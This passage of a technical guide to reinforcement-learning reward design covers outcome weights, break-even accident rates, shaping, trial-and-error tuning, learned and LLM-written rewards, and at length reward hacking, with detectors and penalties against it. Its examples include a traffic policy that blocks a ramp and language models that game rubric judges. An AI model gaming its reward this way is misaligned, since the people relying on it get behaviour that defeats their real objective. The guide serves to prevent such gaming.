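| Cold weekend | €70 | €30 | 40 | −140 |

The reward ranks the cold weekend higher. If the operator prefers the warm week, the earlier answer of €1 was too low, and w₁ has to exceed €1.25. Each ranked pair narrows the range of possible weights. If no weights fit all the rankings, the list of outcomes is probably incomplete, or a weighted sum is the wrong form. When prices change often, another option is multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a set of policies and lets the operator choose the weights later.

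### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank every outcome correctly and still accept far too much risk. Suppose a self-driving car gets +10 for a completed trip, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. The order is right. If a fraction q of trips ends in a crash, driving and parking have the same expected return when

10(1 − q) − 100q = 0, so q = 10/110 = 1/11.

Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as fewer than one trip in eleven ends in a crash. In general, with a reward S for success, a penalty C for a crash and 0 for doing nothing, the break-even crash rate is S/(S + C). Lowering that rate to one crash in 100,000 trips requires a penalty of about a million.

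The same calculation works for the heat store. If an aggressive schedule saves €2 a night and a burst pipe costs €20,000, the break-even rate is about one burst in 10,000 nights (27 years). At that rate, an operator with 500 buildings would have about 18 bursts a year, though the risk may sound acceptable for one building.

Large penalties can cause trouble in training. Some algorithms clip rewards to a narrow range, which Knox and colleagues list as a trap. If the range is −1 to 1, a reward of +10 and a penalty of a million become +1 and −1, so a policy that crashes on half its trips breaks even. One argument for keeping penalties low is that a beginner policy crashes so often that it would learn from a realistic penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty shouldn't depend on how well the policy currently drives. They suggest starting with a better policy, or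 with a small penalty that rises to its true value during training.

### Eight checks and what they found

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to published work on autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
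| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints on how to act that may change the best policy | 13 of 19 contained hints; none of the 8 studied closely came with a safety guarantee |
| Order of outcomes | The reward ranks two outcomes differently from people | 7 of 9 scored a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The break-even accident rate is higher than people accept | The other 2 broke even at one crash per 1.02 km and per 0.11 km |
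| Loopholes | A trained policy repeats unwanted behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic case; one racing car hugged the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no term | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count; a crash penalty and a repair-cost term, for example, would both include damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until a policy looked good | All 8 teams that described their process |
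| Incomplete description | The reward, discount factor, time step or stopping rule is missing | 9 of 10 papers |

Whether a reward fails for missing outcomes is partly a matter of judgement. In the journal version, Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) counted a term as missing if the reward did not cover one of eight broad concerns, such as fuel, passenger experience or obeying the law.

Some driving rewards can score a crash higher than staying still. The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that drives well and crashes halfway earns about 500 points, while a parked car earns nothing. Another reward deducted one point per second and 10 points for a collision. If the crash ended the episode, a car stuck behind an obstacle would lose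 more by waiting for 15 seconds than by driving into it.

The figure of 0.11 km comes from a reward for crossing an intersection: +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Crossing takes about four seconds and returns 0.8. Waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1, and a crash halfway returns −10.1. If p is the probability of success at break-even,

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.83.

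Trying to cross scores higher than waiting even if nearly one attempt in six ends in a crash. The crossing is 20 metres long, so this is about one crash every 110 metres. The stricter reward still permits one crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

These calculations concern only the rewards and don't show that the trained cars drove this badly. They depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error in the assumptions. One of the rewards that failed the check on the order of outcomes was for a racing video game. The larger uncertainty is whether commercial developers, whose rewards are mostly private, do any better.

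### Shaping, and how to do it safely

Thirteen of the 19 driving rewards included hints to help the policy start learning. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, an untrained policy that moves at random may never receive any reward to learn from. *Reward shaping* adds rewards that guide the policy toward the goal.

In a well-known failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. They first rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If the bonus were one point per metre, a circle that took the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres away would earn 40 points a lap, and the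 bicycle could repeat it indefinitely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give hints without this risk. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state looks, and adds to each step's reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

which is the discount factor times the next potential, minus the current one. A step to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and a step back costs something.

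The best policy stays the same because the bonuses cancel. Over T steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has potential zero, or if the task never ends and γᵀ shrinks to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

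Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in kilometres, the start is 3 km away and γ is 0.9. Riding straight there earns bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which after discounting add up to 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. A rider who goes one kilometre forward, one back and then on to the goal earns 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the discounted total is also 3. The bonuses favour neither route, so which one is better depends only on the original reward.

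According to Knox, designers often overlook the conditions of this guarantee. They can easily break one by forgetting to set the potentials of terminal states to zero. If episodes can end in different states, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) then favours some endings over others. The guarantee also covers only the best possible policy, so shaping may change what a neural network learns if training stops early, for better or worse. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping sped up training only slightly, but it was less sensitive to the size of the bonuses, which makes tuning easier.

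Knox recommends keeping the hints in a separate function and plotting the return during training both with them (the shaped return) and without them (the true return). If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the policy is earning reward from the hints at the expense of the task. With a single combined reward, the designers would see only the shaped return.

### Tuning by trial and error

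Designers commonly write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports that 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed had designed their latest reward this way.

The test task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. A reward for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry.

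The rankings of rewards barely carried over from one training set-up to another. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Changing only the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Comparing four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward averaged about 232,000 fed steps with one algorithm and 107 with another. Some disagreement is unsurprising when the discount factor changes, because it is part of the objective. But the correlation was nearly as low when only the learning rate changed, which is not part of the objective.

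Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to solve the task, with a small bonus for the best results. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour if fully optimised. When they were in opposite corners, 47% did, and the people who wrote the others had specified a different task without noticing.

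The usual mistake was to score how good each situation is and forget that the scores add up. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The ranking seems reasonable, but these values make drinking forever the best policy. An agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, while one that leaves for the food may get thirsty on the way and lose points. About 83% of participants scored situations this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Nearly all (97%) added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them.

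The study also reports that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to their own set-up. This figure is less convincing because it counts anyone whose earlier attempt clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms, which gives each reward three chances to fail. The participants also had only an hour and worked on a toy problem about finding food and water on a grid. Engineers with months to work might do better, though their task would be much harder.

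An overfitted reward may produce different behaviour in a deployed system when the training setup changes, for example if engineers tune the reward on short runs and then train the final policy for ten times as long, or switch algorithms a year later. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and stays fixed, and one that engineers may tune to help training. Knox and colleagues allow changes to the first only when the designers have learned something about what they want from observed behaviour. If a trained policy runs up a demand charge that nobody had thought of, they should add the charge to the reward. They should not lower the weight on discomfort because the algorithm then learns faster, since that would change the task to suit the algorithm.

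### Rewards inferred from people

Designers can also infer the reward from data. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which an expert's recorded behaviour would be a good policy. Preference learning shows people pairs of trajectories and asks which is better. The usual model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B)),

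where G is the return under the unknown reward. The algorithm then fits a reward that makes the recorded answers likely. A difference of 2 in return, for example, corresponds to choosing A about 88% of the time.

Learning a reward from data is useful for outcomes that people recognise but can't easily write down. Passengers can tell when a car has braked too late for comfort, even if it stopped safely, but that feeling is hard to express as a formula. However, many rewards fit the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out which changes to a reward each type of data can't reveal. Some of these changes are harmless. For instance, demonstrations can't reveal potential-based shaping, but it never changes the best policy. Other changes can cause problems. If an operator always filled the tank at 2 a.m., the logs are consistent with wanting to save money, but also with wanting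 to run the heater at night. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour until the cheap hours move to midday. Combining several kinds of data, or demonstrations from several tasks, narrows the range of rewards that fit.

Learned rewards are also hard to check. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate one without already knowing the right answer, and they consider blind trust unacceptable where safety is at stake. Most of their eight checks still work on learned rewards, because the checks don't depend on where the reward came from. For example, an engineer can use a learned reward to score a crash, a parked car and a completed trip, then calculate its break-even rate. But many methods learn only the weights and still need a person to choose which outcomes the reward includes. If that person leaves out a demand charge, the learned reward will leave it out too.

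*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines the two approaches. A person writes a reward, and the algorithm treats it as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces there).

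The constant β sets how competent the designer is assumed to be. Bayes' rule then gives a range of plausible true rewards. If the designer wrote the heat-store reward for a building without a demand charge, the lack of a term for peak demand shows only that peaks didn't matter there. In a building with such a charge, the algorithm remains uncertain about whether peaks matter and can plan cautiously.

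The experiment with food and water supports this idea, since many participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. It also exposes a weakness, because people who forget that rewards accumulate make a systematic mistake, and a model that assumes errors are random may misinterpret what they meant. The method must also include the features that might matter, because it can't represent uncertainty about features it leaves out. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same principle to reduce the designer's work. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the algorithm infers one that explains them all. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this was faster and easier than writing one reward for all the environments, and it produced better results.

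### Rewards written by language models

A reward is usually a short computer program, so a language model can write one. The best-known early example is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code and had it write a batch of candidate rewards. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on each candidate, and a separate score measured how well each policy did the task. GPT-4 then used the best candidate and its training statistics to write the next batch. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks, which were mostly in robotics.

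The approach can try far more candidates than a person can, and it produces readable code, which is easier to inspect than a reward stored in a neural network. But Eureka's search depended on the separate task score, which people had to supply. If the score for the heat store is the energy bill, nothing in the search favours a reward that includes the demand charge, even with newer models that are much better programmers than GPT-4 was. The score now defines the task, so it needs the same ranked examples and indifference calculations as a hand-written reward.

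Automated search is also trial-and-error design, only faster, so its results can overfit in the same way. Booth and colleagues note that automated methods usually find a reward first and then tune the algorithm around it. Since the best reward depends on the algorithm, they suggest searching for both together. A simpler precaution is to train a new policy on the winning reward with a second algorithm and check whether it still does well on the task score.

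## Testing whether the reward can be gamed

A reward can correctly rank every outcome its designers considered and still fail when a policy finds one they didn't. The checks in the previous section need only the reward and some arithmetic, but to find the remaining failures, engineers have to train policies on the reward and see how well they achieve the intended objective, which most of the research calls the *true reward*.

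### The car that stops on the ramp

Suppose a road authority controls some automated cars where a ramp joins a motorway. It wants short journeys but rewards the controller for the average speed of all cars, which is easier to measure. Ten cars are on the main road and five on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone has to slow down, and all fifteen travel at 15 metres per second. If the first ramp car stops for ever, the four behind it are stuck too, and the main road flows at 30 metres per second:

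mean speed = (10 × 30 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 20.

Stopping raises the reward from 15 to 20, while five journeys never end.

At these speeds, blocking the ramp raises the mean speed whenever the main road has more cars than the ramp. With five cars on the main road and ten on the ramp, blocking the ramp would lower the mean speed to 10. Engineers who tested the reward only when the ramp was busier than the main road would miss the problem.

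Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt observed this behaviour in a traffic simulator in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Small networks learned to merge the automated cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but greatly increased the average journey time.

### Two definitions of a reward that can be gamed

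Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite order:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. Merging and blocking the ramp are such a pair.

The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

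The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns 0.5 on both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic with probability 0.4, earns 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, however, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward always exists.

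An unhackable proxy would be safe under any training method, but the definition is so strict that almost every practical reward fails it. A proxy can fail however little the true return falls and however unlikely training is to find the bad policy. Even harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward count. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet a policy that did so would make the dishwashing reward hackable. They stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking.

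Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose a proxy. People picture normal behaviour and pick a measure that goes with success there. In ordinary driving, higher speeds do mean shorter journeys, because hardly anyone parks on a ramp. The definition therefore needs a *base policy*, such as human driving, and has two parts:

- The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
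- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible and sets a threshold for failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that it is less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its repair method produces rewards that are not hackable in this weaker sense.

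The heat store from the first section shows the difference. The second half of training raised the saving on energy but cut the saving on the whole bill from €65 to €50. The two rewards therefore rank the half-trained and fully trained policies in opposite order, which makes the pair hackable. With the timer as the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because the fully trained policy still saves €50 compared with the timer. Their definition suits the decision whether to replace the timer, but it doesn't count the €15 lost in the second half of training, and a poor base policy makes it easy for a trained policy to avoid the label.

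### More capable policies, worse results

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments and trained policies on each, varying the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True return fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
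| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 restrictions | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 restrictions | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Reward for surviving without shooting | No | No |
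| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In five cases the true return fell, and in four of these the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. These changes were hard to predict from the behaviour of the smaller networks, which in the merging task just merged.

The results depend partly on which reward the researchers called the true one. For insulin dosing, Pan and colleagues took the patient's costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. The larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. Many patients would gladly pay more than that for lower risk, so this result is more debatable as a failure than the blocked ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues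 later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

Four other findings matter for testing:

- A high correlation between the two rewards was no protection. Over 30 runs of each policy it was usually strongly positive, even where the true return fell.
- Letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely left the proxy return in the traffic task about the same but lowered the true return.
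- More COVID-19 testing, which gave the policy better information, also slightly lowered the true return.
- Longer training on the Atari proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true return and then lowered it, although this proxy is not among the five cases.

This 2022 result came from small networks and proxies that the researchers had designed to be flawed, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. Later work supports the basic effect. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed proxies in five environments, three of them from the earlier study, and all five policies did worse than the base policy. Karwowski and colleagues found that true return fell in some of their small artificial problems, and that the fall was less severe for agents with a shorter horizon.

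*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a language model that assigns rewards by judging answers. Policies discovered a bias sooner when it was more entangled with real quality. Most of that analysis used one model with four billion parameters, and neither of the other two studies compared networks of different sizes. The evidence that gaming occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases with model size.

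### The geometry, and when to stop training

Karwowski and colleagues turn their geometric explanation, outlined in the first section, into a rule for when to stop training. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and the environment confines these points within flat walls. Each reward is an arrow, and a policy's return measures how far its point lies along the arrow. The angle θ between the proxy and true arrows measures how much the rewards disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 90° progress on one does not predict progress on the other.

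Training moves the point along the proxy arrow until it hits a wall, then along the wall in the direction that still raises the proxy return. Suppose θ is 45° and the wall turns the path 53° away from the proxy arrow, on the side away from the true one. One unit of movement then raises the proxy return by cos 53° ≈ 0.60. But the path is 98° from the true arrow, so the true return falls by about 0.14. If the wall had turned the path by only 37°, the true return would have risen.

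Nobody knows on which side of the proxy the true arrow lies, so the stopping rule assumes the worst. If the path has turned by an angle φ, the true return could fall as soon as φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. In terms of measurable quantities, training should stop at the first step where

(gain in proxy return) / (change in visit frequencies) < sin θ × (length of the proxy arrow).

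The left side is the proxy gain per unit of changed behaviour. Training can continue until this rate drops to 17% of its maximum when θ = 10°, but has to stop at 87% when θ = 60°, so designers should stop earlier the less they trust the proxy.

In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true return but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses this reward because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would keep rising. The rule also needs an upper limit on θ. Training stops too early if the limit is too high, and the protection may vanish if it is too low. Estimating visit frequencies in a large environment also takes substantial resources, and the estimates are noisy.

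A simpler option, if the operator can occasionally measure the intended objective, is to save the policy at regular intervals and keep the version that does best on that measure. For the heat store, that would be the version that saves 65 instead of 50.

### Keeping separate measurements

Engineers can detect the two returns diverging only if they record the intended objective separately from the reward. For the motorway, they could record journey times, the ramp's queue length and the longest time any car has stood still.

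These metrics need as much care as the reward. Suppose a journey is one kilometre long. When cars merge from the ramp, every car takes 67 seconds. When the ramp is blocked, ten cars take 33 seconds and the other five never arrive. The average time for completed journeys would therefore halve. The metric has to count unfinished journeys, for example by including the time each car has spent on the road so far.

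Some objectives are impractical to measure at every step, but occasional measurements are still useful. Engineers could calculate the full electricity bill for one simulated week in every hundred, or ask an experienced operator to judge a few recordings. Doing without such information is difficult. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested several ways of suppressing reward hacking in language models and found that all of them relied on some access to the true reward or to labels showing which attempts had cheated.

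Training logs can also show when gaming begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested an automated agent that searches the logs for this point. The researchers had planted the biases, so they knew the right answer. The agent did better than general-purpose coding agents and monitors that read the model's reasoning at fixed steps. However, the agent doesn't repair the reward, and real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones.

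### Varying effort and network size

The next test is to train several policies on the same reward, varying the amount of training and the network size, and plot their proxy and intended returns together. If both rise, the test has found no sign of gaming within that range. If the proxy return rises while the intended return falls, engineers can compare the policies just before and after the two diverge to find out what changed.

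Because the change in behaviour can be abrupt, the range of policy sizes tested should extend beyond the one the operator plans to use. A smooth trend up to that size is weak evidence of how a larger policy will behave. The results of Pan and colleagues suggest repeating the test after an upgrade that gives the policy finer control or better sensors, even if the reward stays the same. Engineers should also vary the test conditions, such as the number of cars on the ramp.

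### Comparing behaviour with a trusted controller

When the intended objective is hard to measure, unusual behaviour may still reveal that a policy is gaming the reward. Pan and colleagues tested this idea by giving a detector a trusted policy that performed acceptably but not outstandingly. In the merging task, this policy was a tiny network with four hidden units. The detector runs the unknown policy and regularly compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action in the current situation. It then takes the average or range of the differences over the run and treats a large value as suspicious.

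The results were uneven. Each score below is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. Both columns use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

| Task and flaw | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
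| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector tested scored below 60% on at least one task. The scores are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies and one researcher labelled them. Detection is difficult partly because a better policy also differs from the trusted one. Comparing a policy with the trusted one is therefore more useful for choosing which runs a person should watch than for approving a policy automatically.

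### Searching for high-reward oddities

Engineers can also look for gaming by sorting simulated runs by reward and watching the highest-scoring ones. A car that stands still for ten minutes in one of these runs is easy to notice. The same search also turns up simulator errors that lead to high rewards. In the Atari game, some policies earned a high reward through a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running.

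A more active approach is to train or instruct a second agent to find exploits. The developers of the language model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) had an agent attack their coding environments, closed the gaps it found and ran it again until it found none. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to find flaws in a learned reward and a second network to recognise the exploits. A search that finds nothing means that any remaining flaw takes more effort to find, but it doesn't prove that the reward is safe, because a stronger agent might succeed.

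The best way to fix an exploit is usually to correct the reward, for instance by replacing average speed with journey time. Engineers can also subtract a fixed penalty whenever a detector flags the exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, such penalties let the true reward recover and keep improving during training. But Pan and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a detector may learn to evade it. Engineers should therefore keep at least one measurement out of training and use it only for checking.

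### Penalising departure from a base policy

Designers who can't find every flaw can limit how far training moves the policy from behaviour they already trust. Training then maximises

proxy return − λ × distance from the base policy,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The base policy is usually the baseline controller or a network that imitates it. For their traffic experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used a network that imitated a standard model of human driving. For insulin dosing, it imitated a tuned PID controller.

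Researchers usually measure the distance between policies by comparing their action probabilities, which are easy to obtain. But small differences in action can add up to a large difference in outcome. Suppose that a car on the ramp has a 0.1% chance each second of stopping for good under the base policy and a 1% chance under a new one. The probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but after five minutes 74% of the cars are still moving under the base policy and only 5% under the new one. Once a car has stopped, both policies leave it there, so the penalty stops growing. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar pattern with insulin, where slightly smaller doses at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

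The alternative is to compare how much time the two policies spend in each state, or on each combination of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, written χ²:

χ² = average of (new policy's share of time / base policy's share of time) − 1,

where the average is over the new policy's visits. If the new policy spends half its time in a state where the base policy spends 1%, χ² is about 24. If the base policy spends only 0.1% there, χ² is about 249. The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio, rises only from 1.6 to 2.8. Chi-squared therefore reacts much more strongly to behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with a KL penalty, a policy can still reach an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the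 base policy if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. The learned rewards they examined did not appear to have such errors.

Comparing visited states also gives a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

Both gains are improvements over the base policy in average reward per step, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3/0.8 ≈ 0.38, while a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true gain. The proof requires that the new policy only do things the base policy sometimes does. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities can almost never give this kind of guarantee. An exception is a language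 model that writes a single response, where the two ways of measuring distance are the same.

A large system has too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell which of the two policies visited a given state. Its output estimates the ratio of the time the two policies spend in each state, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the reward. Training alternates between the policy and the second network.

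### Results in five environments, and the cost

The table shows the median true return over five training runs, for the penalty strength that worked best. Higher is better. Both penalties use chi-squared divergence, and the penalty on visits compares state-action pairs. In the last environment, a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where it sees all the plants as wet.

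| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same penalty | not tested |
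| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. Penalising action probabilities prevented most of this decline, but did not improve on the base policy in the COVID-19 and insulin tasks. Penalising visits did better in all four environments where the two penalties differ.

Comparing the penalised policies with the last column shows how much improvement the penalty gives up. In traffic, training on the true reward improved on the base policy by 1.35, and the penalty on visits achieved 1.13, or 84% of that improvement. The share was 86% for insulin but only 11% for COVID-19, where good policies are apparently very different from anything the base policy does. In the tomato task, the penalised policy did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the last column isn't a strict upper limit.

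The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. These are the traffic results for the penalty on visits:

| Strength λ | Median true return (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 |

At 0.00001, the policy still gamed the reward. At 0.00002, the median looked good, but the runs varied so widely that at least one must have failed badly. At 0.0002, the policy was safe, but its improvement over the base policy was less than half of the best achieved.

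Laidlaw and colleagues used the true return to choose the best penalty strength, λ. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this is impossible when the true reward is unknown, so the results above are closer to a best case. The theory suggests setting λ to the standard deviation of the proxy times √(1 − r²). In the traffic task, the standard deviation was 0.0002, so a correlation of 0.8 would give 0.00012, which is on the safe side of the table but loses some performance. Engineers who are unsure of the correlation should assume a low one, because too strong a penalty loses only part of the gain, while too weak a penalty can be far worse than keeping the old controller.

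Liu and colleagues also found that penalised policies still reached situations that the base policy never visits. The second network had received too little training to recognise them, and training it longer reduced the problem. Their method trains the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with an assumed correlation. It outperformed the earlier method on worst-case return, as expected since it optimises for that, and remained competitive on true return. One version also lists the reward terms that the worst case relies on, so designers know where to look for a flaw.

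A penalty on visits can also rule out the improvement the operator wanted. If the base policy is a timer that never filled the heat store above 70%, the penalty will discourage filling it further, however much money that would save. The engineers could first set the timer to fill the heat store completely for a few weeks, check that nothing goes wrong, and then use the timer with this new setting as the base policy.

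## Building and checking the simulator

Most of the tests in the previous section ran in simulators, so their results are only as reliable as the simulators. How accurate a simulator must be depends on what the engineers want from it.

### Two uses for a simulator

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Nan Jiang, 2025) distinguishes a "digital twin" from a "vibe simulator". A digital twin closely replicates the real system, and engineers deploy the policy they train in it. A vibe simulator is a rough model that captures only the essential behaviour. Engineers use it to debug their training pipeline, then discard the resulting policy and run the same pipeline on data from the real system.

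Jiang suggested building a simulator for a project to optimise a wireless network. A collaborator objected that modelling the reflection of radio waves would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator was thinking of a digital twin, while Jiang wanted a simulator that took little work to build and would expose mistakes in the pipeline.

A digital twin used for training needs realistic physics, but it can allow operations that are impossible in the plant, such as restarting from any chosen state. A rough simulator used to test the training pipeline can have crude physics, but it must copy the restrictions on collecting data. If the engineers will have only a year of logs from the heat store's old timer, they should generate a year of logs with a simulated timer and train on those. This test can expose a faulty pipeline with little effort, though a pipeline that passes may still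 fail on the real system.

A digital twin needs far more checking, because its errors can end up in the policy that runs the plant.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap mainly into a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

dynamics gap = average of D( P_sim(· | s, a), P_real(· | s, a) )

perception gap = average of D( O_sim(· | s), O_real(· | s) ).

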